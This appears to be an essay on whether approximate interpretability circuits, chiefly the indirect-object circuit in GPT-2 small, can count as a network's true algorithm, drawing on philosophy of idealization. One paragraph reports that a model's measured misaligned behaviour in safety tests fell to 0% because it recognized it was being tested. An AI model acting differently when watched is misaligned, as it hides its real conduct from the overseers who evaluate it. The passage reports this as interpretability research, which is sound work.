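# Whether an approximate circuit can be a neural network's true algorithm

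## What a circuit is and what it leaves unexplained

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers look inside a network for the parts that produce some behaviour and try to state what each part does. If they succeed, they have a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections, with a stated role for each, offered as the explanation of one behaviour. Most circuits reproduce most of the network's performance on a task, but not all of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, puts incompleteness first among the limits of such explanations: an analysis may find one genuine causal pathway and leave open how many others contribute.

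Circuit explanations have been incomplete since the idea was introduced. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They defined a circuit as a set of features (directions in the network's internal activity that respond to something recognizable, such as a curve) together with the weights that connect them, and they claimed that one can read algorithms off those weights. To test this, they set all the weights for a family of curve-detecting neurons by hand, following their own understanding. The handmade detectors behaved much like the trained ones, but they left out many smaller weights in the trained network whose role the researchers did not understand.

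### The parts of a transformer, and how to remove them

Later work moved to language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these lists the residual stream and treats them as a channel through which the network's parts communicate. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head assigns a weight to each earlier token, which is what "attending" to a token means, and copies something from the tokens with high weights to the current one. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the numbers at each token separately. Both heads and MLPs read from the stream and add their results back to it, where later parts can read them. At the last token, the network converts the stream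 into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a higher logit means a more probable token.

A component is any part of the network that an analyst treats as a unit, such as an attention head, a whole MLP, a single neuron or a learned feature. Components pass information by adding to a shared stream, so an experimenter can replace one component's contribution and run the rest of the network as before.

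Ablation, the simplest swap, replaces a component's output with a value that should carry no information about the task, to see what changes. Zero is a poor choice because later components may depend on the average level of their usual input, and a sudden zero can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation therefore substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference inputs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this removes only the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserves whatever is constant in them.

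Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of the network into another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the internal values from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt again and overwrites one layer's output at one token with the saved value. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that value was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information was somewhere else. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate where the model stores the language of the sentence, and might not affect how it recalls the city.

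The direction of copying also matters. Copying from a working run into a broken one shows which components are enough to restore a behaviour, while copying the other way shows which components the behaviour needs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, repairing A alone doesn't restore C, but damaging A alone breaks it. If either is enough, repairing A alone restores C, and damaging A alone doesn't break it. An experimenter who damages one component at a time will therefore tend to miss redundant ones.

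### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in GPT-2 small and described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. Researchers still use the circuit's task as a test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same model and the same kind of sentence.

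A typical sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The average difference for GPT-2 small is 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, and the right name has the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. These figures compare only the two names. Among all possible tokens, the right name gets an average probability of 49%, so the 99.3% figure doesn't conflict with the accuracy of roughly 80% that *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports for the same model.

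Wang and colleagues proposed that the model solves the task in three steps:

1. Find the names that have occurred so far.
2. Discard any name that has occurred more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

They then assigned these steps to attention heads. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write into the stream a signal that the name is a repeat, along with where it first appeared. Induction heads produce much the same signal by a longer route, relying on previous token heads, which copy information about a token to the token after it. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move the signal to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. They attend to the second "John" and pass the signal to the name mover heads, which attend less to "John" as a result. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the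 output. The last two of the seven groups are negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right name, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes, and backup name movers, which take over the copying when an experimenter ablates the regular ones. The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Most of them matter at only one place in the sentence, so the circuit uses about 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position.

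The evidence for these roles comes from patching. Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked back. They replaced each head's direct effect on the logits with its effect in a matching sentence about three unrelated people, and identified the name movers as the heads whose replacement changed the score most. They repeated the procedure to find the heads that influence the name movers, then the heads that influence those. To check what the S-inhibition heads transmit, they replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs from sentences in which the two people had exchanged roles. The average score went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favored "John" by almost as much as it had favored "Mary". Intermediate experiments separated two parts of the signal, one for the position of the repeated name and one for its identity. A weighted sum of the two (2.31 for position, 0.99 for identity)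 matched the measured scores with a mean error of 7%. The signal therefore does roughly what the three-step account requires, and this description of the signal is also approximate.

### Where the 87% comes from

To measure how much of the task the circuit accounts for, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside it. They took the replacement values from averages over the three-person sentences, which keep the grammar of each template but contain no repeated name. The 26 remaining heads fell short of the full model by 0.46, which puts them at about 3.10 against 3.56, or 87%. This share is the circuit's faithfulness: how much of the network's performance on the task remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The difference between what the network does and what the circuit predicts is the unexplained residual. (It has nothing to do with the residual stream, in spite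 of the name.)

Here, "everything outside the circuit" covers only attention heads, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running. When they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could not do the task at all. The 87% therefore reflects the 26 heads working together with MLPs that the circuit does not describe.

The shortfall also varies from sentence to sentence. Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement prompt by prompt and found that the circuit often scored well above or well below the full model, with a spread of up to 50 percentage points across the middle half of the prompts. These large errors in both directions partly cancel to give the average shortfall of 0.46, so the circuit matches the model more closely on average than on many individual sentences. The size of the shortfall also varies with the method of ablation.

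Many later papers use a different formula, which takes account of how well the network would do with the relevant information destroyed:

faithfulness = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

"Clean" is the full network's score on the ordinary prompt, and "corrupted" is its score on an altered prompt that calls for a different answer. "Patched" is the score when only the circuit has access to the clean information. Suppose, for illustration, that the corrupted score in Wang's task were 0.5. Using 3.10 as the patched score gives (3.10 − 0.5) / (3.56 − 0.5), or 2.60 / 3.06, which is about 85%. A corrupted score of 2.0 would give about 71%, and a corrupted score of zero would give Wang's 87%. The gap between the circuit and the network is 0.46 in each case, but it is a larger share of the range when the corrupted score is higher, so a faithfulness percentage means little unless the corrupted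 score is known.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used the normalized formula to look for the circuits behind a model's preference for living or lifeless nouns. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a living noun such as "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a lifeless one such as "storm". In each of four models, they enlarged the circuit step by step and took the smallest one that reached 85%. Qwen 3 4B needed only 1.74% of its connections, while the others needed between 7% and 13%. The size of the unexplained part depends on the chosen threshold. A higher threshold would have given larger circuits and a smaller residual, and the formula provides no reason to treat 85% as the point where the mechanism ends.

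### Why a high score is not enough

If a network has two identical circuits that run side by side, either of which can do the task alone, a researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness but miss half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues use this example to motivate a further criterion, completeness, which requires a circuit to contain all the components the network uses for the task. They test for it by removing the same components from the circuit and from the full network and comparing the scores. If the circuit is complete, the scores should stay close whichever components are removed. In the example, the scores differ when the whole known circuit is removed, because the circuit has no components left while the full network still does the task perfectly.

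Twenty-six heads have some 67 million subsets, too many to try, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. They found only small differences between the circuit and the network when they used random subsets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched by picking heads one at a time to make the difference as large as possible, they found subsets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

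Ranking circuits by faithfulness alone can even favour a worse explanation, one that omits more of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit without the negative and backup name movers. Its score was only 0.1 away from the full model's, against 0.46 for the circuit they endorsed. But the simpler circuit was much easier to show to be incomplete, since random removals and removals of whole groups were enough.

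A circuit is minimal if it contains no component that is irrelevant to the task. A faithful and complete circuit need not be minimal, since the entire network, taken as a circuit of itself, is perfectly faithful and complete. Removing one component at a time is not enough to test for minimality, because if two parallel circuits each perform the task, no single removal changes the score and every component looks useless. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether each component mattered once some set of others had been removed. All passed, but some had an effect of only about 1% of the model's score. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers who present a circuit usually claim that it is sufficient for the behaviour, not that it is the smallest sufficient set of components.

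### The question

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system, and these help to locate what is in dispute. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers which representations it uses and the steps by which it transforms them. The implementational level covers the machinery that carries out those steps. For GPT-2 small, "supply the name of the person who receives the object" belongs to the computational level, the three steps about repeated names to the algorithmic level, and the heads and their weights to the implementational level.

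Several algorithms can usually perform the same task. A program that parsed the sentence, found the subject of the last clause and output the other name would match the three-step procedure on all of Wang's original sentences. The two would differ if an extra sentence mentioned Mary again, so that both names were repeated. The parser would be unaffected, but a system that strictly discarded repeated names would have no name left to output. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of such cases, up from 0.7%, whereas an extra mention of John did not raise the error rate (0.4%). This is evidence that the model detects repeats rather than parsing the sentence. But it still ranked the right name higher about three times in four, and Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand why.

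People in the field do call a circuit the network's algorithm, which is a claim at Marr's middle level. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit as "the small mechanism the model actually uses". Barez and colleagues are more cautious and allow that a circuit may capture only part of the underlying computation.

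Insisting on a perfect match would not solve the problem. The weights of GPT-2 small and the operations that combine them already describe the network perfectly. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, argue that such a description would be useless as an explanation of what a model does in a specific context. On the account they draw on, a mechanistic explanation has to identify the parts responsible for a phenomenon and show how their interactions produce it, which means leaving out most of the network. But besides leaving parts out, the indirect-object circuit gives different numbers from the full network when run on its own, and under some ablations very different ones.

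Can a circuit be the algorithm a network runs if their outputs differ? One answer is no, because a circuit is only a convenient summary of what the network does on a certain range of inputs. Another compares the circuit to a frictionless plane in physics, an idealization that is false in known respects but still explanatory. A third treats the circuit as a real pattern, a regularity that exists at its own level because it is more compact than the raw data and supports prediction, even if some of the data deviate from it. The most demanding answer is that the circuit is the network's algorithm if intervening on a variable in the algorithm and intervening on the matching state in the network have matching effects.

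## The view that a circuit is only a summary

On the most sceptical answer, a circuit may help with prediction, but it does not state the procedure that the network follows. The simplest case for this view is an argument from exactness:

1. An algorithm fixes the output for every input it accepts.
2. If two procedures give different outputs for the same input, they are different algorithms.
3. A circuit, run on its own, gives different outputs from the network.
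4. So the circuit is not the algorithm that the network runs.
5. Only the complete set of weights and operations gives exactly the network's outputs, so if the network runs any algorithm, it is that one.

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small scores lower than the full model on average, and its scores are often further off on single sentences, so the claim that the outputs differ seems well supported. But these scores are differences between logits, whereas the three-step procedure about repeated names outputs a name. If we count only which of the two names comes out ahead, the full model agrees with the procedure on 99.3% of the original sentences. A defender of the circuit can therefore remove most of the mismatch by describing the output more coarsely. However, when a sentence repeats both names, the strict procedure outputs nothing while the model still prefers one of them, and one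 such case is enough for the argument from exactness.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a similar conclusion about a different kind of explanation. She discusses models used by courts and hospitals that are too complicated or too secret for anyone to follow. A common remedy is to build a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the first one's predictions, and offer it as the explanation. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because if the simple model were completely faithful to what the original computes, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. So every such explanation misdescribes the model for some inputs. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't be certain which explanations are correct has no good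 reason to trust them or the model.

(The 87% for GPT-2 small is a share of an average score, not of cases, so it doesn't mean that the circuit gets 13% of sentences wrong.)

Rudin also argues that agreement would not be enough. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can mimic one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through those correlations. She would call such fitted models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

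How much of this applies to circuits? The COMPAS mistake is less of a danger, because a circuit is made of the network's own parts. When Wang and colleagues swapped the outputs of the S-inhibition heads and saw the preferred name change, they were intervening on the model's computation, not fitting a substitute to its answers. The point about fidelity does carry over, though it has a gap. "Completely faithful" can mean that a description reproduces every detail, or only that it contains nothing false. A road map that omits footpaths can be right about every road. Rudin's argument works against descriptions that are supposed to stand in for the whole model, and it doesn't touch descriptions that are true as far as they go. Unfortunately for the defender, a circuit run on its own also gets numbers wrong, so this defence covers only part of the problem. (Another defence grants the errors and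 points out that physics relies on useful falsehoods too, which is the idea behind treating circuits as idealizations.)

### Adding with small errors

An ordinary computer will usually return 0.30000000000000004 for 0.1 + 0.2. The standard format stores a number with 53 significant binary digits, and 0.1 has no finite expansion in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. The computer therefore rounds both 0.1 and 0.2 to the nearest numbers it can represent, then rounds again when it adds them. Because of this rounding, the way a sum is grouped can change its result. Computing (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

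Nobody concludes that computers don't add. Yet the argument from exactness would lead to that conclusion, since the machine's outputs differ from true sums.

A purist could accept this and say that the machine runs a different algorithm, called floating-point addition. But neural networks use the same kind of arithmetic. Matrix multiplication involves long sums, and chips differ in the order in which they add the terms, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. By the purist's standard, moving GPT-2 small from one chip to another could change its algorithm. "The complete set of weights and operations" would also be inexact unless it included the rounding rule and the order of every addition on a particular machine. These consequences seem to be strong reasons to revise the original argument.

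The sceptic's better answer is that rounding error is special because the IEEE 754 standard, which nearly all processors follow, prescribes it in advance. By default, the machine must return the representable number closest to the exact sum of two stored numbers. Unless the sum is too large to represent, the result is off by at most one part in 2^53, or about nine quadrillion. This limit holds for every pair of stored numbers, including pairs no one has tried, and engineers can use it to work out how far a long calculation may drift. They can also describe exactly what the machine does, which is to add and then round.

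Circuits rarely come with a limit on their error or a rule for recovering the model's actual scores. The shortfall of the indirect-object circuit is only an average, and Wang and colleagues derive no limit on how far the circuit might be off for a new sentence. They also have no rule that turns "discard the repeated name" into the model's scores. They come closest with the weighted sum that describes the S-inhibition signal, but the error they give for it is also an average.

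The floating-point example defeats the original argument but suggests a more reasonable requirement. A procedure that makes errors can still be a system's algorithm if we can say how large the errors get and on which inputs they occur. Most circuits don't meet this requirement today, but the argument doesn't show that no circuit could.

### An exact description that explains little

The argument from exactness concluded that the weights and operations are the network's real algorithm. Whether they are depends on what an algorithm is, and computer scientists have no agreed definition. In *Mathematical Informatics*, Seiller (2026) proposes defining an algorithm as a finite diagram of states joined by arrows, each labeled with an operation on some kind of data. A program implements the algorithm if one can obtain the program by replacing each arrow with code that carries out its operation.

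Seiller's running example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The method divides one number by the other, then repeats with the divisor and the remainder until the remainder is zero. One version calculates the remainder by repeated subtraction, and another doesn't specify how to calculate it. Every program that implements the first version also implements the second, but a program can implement the second and calculate remainders some other way. A single program therefore implements many algorithms, at different levels of detail.

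This weakens the claim that if the network runs any algorithm, it is the full set of weights and operations. That full set could be one of the network's algorithms, and shorter ones could exist too. Euclid's method also shows that a faithful account need not equal the original, since the open version is true of the program but much less detailed. But Seiller's definition doesn't directly support approximate circuits, because it requires each piece of code to carry out its operation exactly. He leaves implementation "up to some error" for later work.

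Seiller grants that a neural network's complete sequence of matrices, with each matrix operation as a single step, is formally an algorithm in his sense. He argues that it is uninformative, because people also expect to be able to understand and communicate an algorithm. He therefore adds a condition on length, which uses a function f for which f(n)/n shrinks towards zero as n increases. A program has an f-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm whose size is at most f of the program's size. If f is the square root, a program of a million symbols needs an algorithm of at most a thousand symbols. An algorithm that is always half as long as its program does not qualify under any such f. Seiller doesn't say which f is the right one.

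He then states that as programs get longer, the proportion that have a succinct algorithm tends to zero. He presents this as an immediate consequence of standard counting arguments and does not write out the proof, but a small case illustrates the counting. There are 2^1000 possible programs of 1,000 bits. Suppose a succinct description has at most 100 bits. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^100 = 2^101 − 1 such descriptions. If each description yields one program, then at most that many programs have a succinct description. Their share of the total is less than 2^101 / 2^1000 = 2^−899, which is less than one in 10^270.

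Seiller's result depends on each description yielding one program. When he connects succinctness with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data, he assumes a fixed procedure for turning an algorithm into a program. Without that assumption the count fails, because one algorithm can fit any number of programs. In the loosest version of his definition, where the labels have no fixed meaning, a diagram with a single arrow fits every program. The result is therefore about descriptions from which one could rebuild the whole program bit for bit. Three steps about repeated names are not enough to rebuild the weights of GPT-2 small, and nobody has offered them for that purpose.

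The count also doesn't settle the matter because trained networks are not random programs. Training selects weights that do well on data full of regularities, and a fact about nearly all programs may be false of the few that training selects. Nearly all possible grids of pixels look like static, for example, but photographs compress well. But training starts from random weights and may leave some of that randomness in place, so we can't assume that a trained network has a short algorithm either. Seiller leaves the question open, but suggests that if trained networks do have such structure, we should be able to describe it from the training data, whatever kind of machine runs the network.

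All this leaves the sceptic with a more interesting position than the one in the numbered argument. Perhaps the network has no algorithm short enough for people to understand, only the weights, and a circuit summarizes a computation that has no shorter exact account. The count makes this position possible but gives no evidence for it in the case of any particular trained network. (Whether a short description would show that a circuit is real, and not merely handy, is the main issue for the view of circuits as real patterns.)

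### Whose purposes a simplification serves

So far, this report has treated exactness as the ideal and every departure from it as a defect. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta rejects that ideal in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), a book about neuroscience. No model in neuroscience captures a neural system in its full complexity, which might suggest that all such models are false or at least deficient. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, a summary of the book's conclusions, Chirimuuta traces this worry to a common form of scientific realism, which holds that the best theories represent things just as they are in nature, independently of us. Simplified models fall short of that standard in every science, yet science still succeeds, and she takes this as a reason to give up the standard.

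Chirimuuta's alternative is "haptic realism", named after the word for active touch. On this view, scientists learn about an object by handling it, and they shape it in the process. They usually want something from it, such as a treatment or a device, so they simplify to isolate the causal relations they can use for control. Their results therefore reflect their purposes as well as the brain. Even the objects of their understanding are partly artefacts, like laboratory animals bred to make certain causal relations easier to see. Haueis, in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, reports that she also warns against treating the patterns in a model as features of reality. His example is the "simple cell" of the visual cortex, which she regards as an ideal pattern constructed by researchers. Figdor, in *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, places Chirimuuta between "pure constructivism"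 and standard scientific realism, but much closer to constructivism.

This argument about brains can easily be extended to circuits. Wang and colleagues chose the sentence templates, the score, the reference sentences for the ablations, and the attention head as the unit. Punzo and colleagues chose to stop enlarging their circuits at 85%. Other choices might have produced different circuits. Researchers still have to make these choices, but they are easier to check than in neuroscience, because anyone can download the weights of GPT-2 small and measure what a simplification loses, while nobody has a complete description of a brain.

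Haueis also summarizes a realist reply by the philosopher Zoe Drayson, who argues that realists can accept convoluted theories and irregular models, provided that these give us knowledge of a world independent of our minds. She grants that practical goals may guide how scientists acquire knowledge, but she doesn't think this threatens realism, because how someone came to a result is separate from whether the result is justified.

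Drayson's reply works well for individual findings about circuits. Wang and colleagues had their own reasons for picking the task, but those reasons did not make the model favour the wrong name when they swapped the signal about the repeated name. Anyone who repeats the experiment on the same sentences should get the same result, whatever their purpose. The reply works less well for the boundary of a circuit. If a connection belongs to the circuit at a threshold of 90% but not at 85%, its membership depends partly on the researcher's choice of threshold. A sceptic can therefore say that the components' effects are facts about the network, but that the circuit is a researcher's selection from them.

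Chirimuuta's haptic realism depends on the idea that researchers causally interact with brains. This raises a difficulty, because it is unclear whether those causal relations depend on minds, a question that Haueis reports from a commentary by Alexandros Constantinou and colleagues. A sceptic about circuits faces much the same question, because every measurement of a circuit's shortfall comes from a causal intervention on the network. Anyone who relies on those measurements has to accept that at least some causal claims about components are simply true.

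### Two standards of success

In practice, interpretability researchers have argued over how much they should care about the unexplained residual. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the aim of completely reverse-engineering networks. Four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended that aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao (2025) hopes for circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour.

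Nanda's team argues that partial understanding is often enough. Its main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The team judges that this method worked even though the researchers had only a very incomplete picture of what was happening inside the model.

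The team also doubts that approximation error is a good measure of progress. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Researchers tried to reduce the error in this approximation, which is never zero, but the team found no clear way to interpret a lower error or to say how low it had to be. It learned more by testing predictions. For example, it had expected classifiers built on these features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The Google DeepMind post therefore proposes that the field judge even ambitious work by how much it helps with tasks, not by approximation error. These need not be engineering tasks. Correctly predicting what an intervention will do also counts, if the prediction could have failed.

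Gao says the pragmatic approach is like debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer for a long time, whereas a proper debugger reveals wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know about. He also expects future systems to differ from present ones, and thinks a fix is more likely to keep working, or at least to fail with some warning, if people know why it worked.

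Gao, then, thinks the residual matters, and he admits that it is large. He says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can think of, so they have to use weaker tests and make them harder over time. He offers his own team's recent circuits as progress. These use about half a dozen neurons and attention channels to explain behaviours about as complex as the indirect-object task, whereas each head in the GPT-2 small circuit contains 64 channels. His team also used a harder ablation, which took the replacement averages from the whole training text rather than from sentences built for the task. The circuit therefore had to work without the information that such sentences share.

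However, these circuits come from new models that the team trained to have few connections, not from existing ones. Gao calls this a subtlety and guesses that the technique will extend to ordinary models. Chirimuuta's comparison with specially bred animals fits this case closely, because the researchers managed to understand a model they had made easier to understand. A skeptic can reasonably ask for the same result in an ordinary model.

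Nanda's team would count a circuit as a success if it helped someone predict or change what a model does, even if it were only a summary. Gao requires more than that, and he acknowledges that no current circuit passes the strongest tests. He takes this as a sign that the work is unfinished, while the kind of sceptic described above would expect circuits to keep failing those tests.

A comment beneath Gao's post gives a reason to side with the sceptic. The commenter argues that answering a question about a network perfectly requires all of the network's detail, because one must show that no hidden structure elsewhere in it would overturn the answer. The commenter once hoped that good but imperfect arguments would come close enough, but became less hopeful because of backup components and heads that work against the right answer, both found in the indirect-object circuit. The commenter also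 finds it unclear why ambitious researchers' work should not count as pragmatic if they settle for imperfect arguments.

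## The view that a circuit is an idealization

A defender of circuits can admit that a circuit gets numbers wrong and still deny that it is only a summary, because an explanation does not have to account for every detail. If it did, most of physics would not count as explanation. Physicists describe a pendulum as if there were no air resistance, and a gas as if its molecules never interacted. They know these descriptions are false but use them with great success. Many false descriptions explain nothing, however, so the defender also has to show that a circuit's errors are of a kind that an explanation can contain.

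*Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), by the philosopher Michael Weisberg, defines idealization as intentionally introducing distortion into scientific theories. This differs from abstraction, which leaves out detail without adding anything false. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, explains distortion with the map of the London Underground. The map abstracts by leaving out most of the streets above the tunnels, and it idealizes by drawing winding tunnels as straight lines.

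Circuits involve both abstraction and idealization. The diagram of the indirect-object circuit leaves out 118 of the attention heads in GPT-2 small, which is abstraction as long as nobody takes their absence to mean that they do nothing. But running the circuit on its own involved idealization, because Wang and colleagues held the outputs of those heads constant at their averages, whereas in the real network the outputs vary from sentence to sentence.

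An experimenter can't avoid some false assumption of this kind. The diagram alone produces no numbers, so to score it, the experimenter has to substitute something for the outputs of the missing heads. Zero, an average and a value from another sentence all differ from what those heads actually output on the sentence being tested. Only the real outputs would be accurate, and computing them for every head means running the whole network. The 87% therefore measures the diagram together with a false assumption about the heads it omits.

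This partly answers the complaint that the circuit's outputs differ from the network's. The diagram could be entirely true, and the wrong numbers could come from the averages. But the diagram would then be a rather weak claim. Researchers usually also want to say that the 26 heads are enough for the task, and they have to run the idealized version to test that.

### Three reasons to idealize

Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) argue in *Idealization* that scientists idealize in three ways, each with its own justification. In Galilean idealization, they distort their description of a system to make a problem manageable and expect to remove the distortions later. In minimalist idealization, they keep only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon and permanently omit or distort the rest. In multiple-models idealization, they use several models that may contradict one another, because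 no single model does everything they want. Sullivan gives the example of chemists, who use both valence bond and molecular orbital models of molecules although they rest on incompatible assumptions.

The indirect-object circuit could be any of these kinds of idealization, depending on how one views the behaviour it leaves unexplained. On the Galilean reading, the circuit is unfinished, and researchers still have to close the gap of 0.46 between its score and the network's. Leo Gao's hope for ever more complete circuits fits this reading. On the minimalist reading, the circuit is already finished. It omits the other heads because they make no difference to the behaviour, and including them would only obscure the ones that do. The claim that the omitted heads make no difference is empirical and may be false.

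On the multiple-models reading, the circuit is one useful description among several. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues come close to this view in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), where they reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts and propose to judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This view seems right when two circuits only group the same heads differently, but it is harder to accept when one circuit implies that a head matters for a behaviour and another implies that it doesn't. Sullivan notes that anyone who relies on several models needs a rule for weighing them when they conflict, and thinks that finding one would take considerable work.

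### Correcting a pendulum

The pendulum shows Galilean idealization at its best. Gravity pulls a pendulum back towards the vertical with a force proportional to the sine of its angle. Textbooks replace the sine with the angle itself, measured in radians, because the two are nearly equal when the angle is small. The time for one full swing back and forth is then

T = 2π √(L/g)

where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The angle doesn't appear, so the formula gives the same time for a wide swing as for a narrow one. But the sine of an angle is smaller than the angle, so the real pull is weaker than the formula assumes and the real swing takes longer. For a pendulum that swings out to an angle θ on each side, the full expression is

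T = 2π √(L/g) × (1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …)

For a pendulum one metre long, this gives the following times in seconds:

| Swing to each side | Simple formula | With the θ² term | With the θ⁴ term as well | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 2.006 | 2.021 | 2.021 | 2.021 |
| 45° | 2.006 | 2.083 | 2.086 | 2.086 |
| 90° | 2.006 | 2.315 | 2.359 | 2.368 |

A pendulum's true period is about 0.8% longer than the simple formula gives when it swings 20 degrees from vertical, and about 18% longer at 90 degrees. Adding one correction to the formula reduces the discrepancy at 90 degrees to 2.3%, and adding a second reduces it to 0.4%. Physicists know where the error comes from and how fast it grows with the angle, and they can make it as small as they like. Someone who uses the simple formula for a grandfather clock is using a formula that is strictly false, but they know how large the error is.

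Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, credit the philosopher Ernan McMullin with the idea of justifying an idealization by removing it. One of his examples is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which ignored the effects of relativity on the electron. Arnold Sommerfeld later included these effects. His model refined Bohr's energy levels and predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, and it gave Bohr's results when the electron moved slowly compared with light. This showed that Bohr's results did not depend on ignoring relativity. Both models treated the proton as having no internal structure, so Sommerfeld's was still idealized, though less so than Bohr's.

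In one respect, a circuit is easier to correct in this way than an idealization in physics. Luo and Chua point out that nobody has a complete representation of any physical system, which is why they reject the demand that scientists work their way back to one. But the weights of GPT-2 small are a complete representation of that network. One could restore the omitted heads' real outputs one head at a time, and the error would be exactly zero once all 118 were restored.

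However, this procedure ends with the whole network, which nobody understands, and each step need not bring the answer closer, as each term in the pendulum series does. Adding the negative and backup name movers to Wang and colleagues' simpler circuit widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.46. These heads are part of the network and affect the score, so adding them made the description more complete. The gap presumably widened because errors in the simpler circuit had been cancelling each other. A small gap therefore doesn't mean that there is little left to correct.

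Luo and Chua defend a weaker standard that circuits have a better chance of meeting. They argue that checking an idealized model only requires showing that it stays close to a more realistic one within some stated range. They also cite the philosopher of physics John Earman's principle that an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when the idealizations are removed. The main result about the S-inhibition heads satisfies this principle. Wang and colleagues swapped the signal about the repeated name while the rest of the model ran as usual, so the switch from "Mary" to "John" did not depend on the averages. The shortfall of 0.46 fails the principle because it appears only when the other heads are held at their averages, and a different substitute would give a different shortfall.

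### How a false description can explain

Some philosophers deny that an idealization has to be removable. Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, criticizes accounts on which only "harmless" or controllable idealizations can explain, and argues that others can too. This raises the question of what a permanent false assumption contributes. Michael Strevens, Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik have each answered it, and the indirect-object circuit fares somewhat differently under each answer.

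Strevens holds that an explanation should contain only the factors that made a difference to what happened, and that an idealization indicates a factor that made no difference. The standard example is the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature by assuming that molecules don't interact. Sullivan describes how physicists can check this assumption by deriving a more accurate equation with extra terms for the interactions. These terms become vanishingly small at low pressure and high temperature. So the assumption is false, but it correctly indicates that the interactions don't matter under those conditions. They do matter at high pressure, where the law fails.

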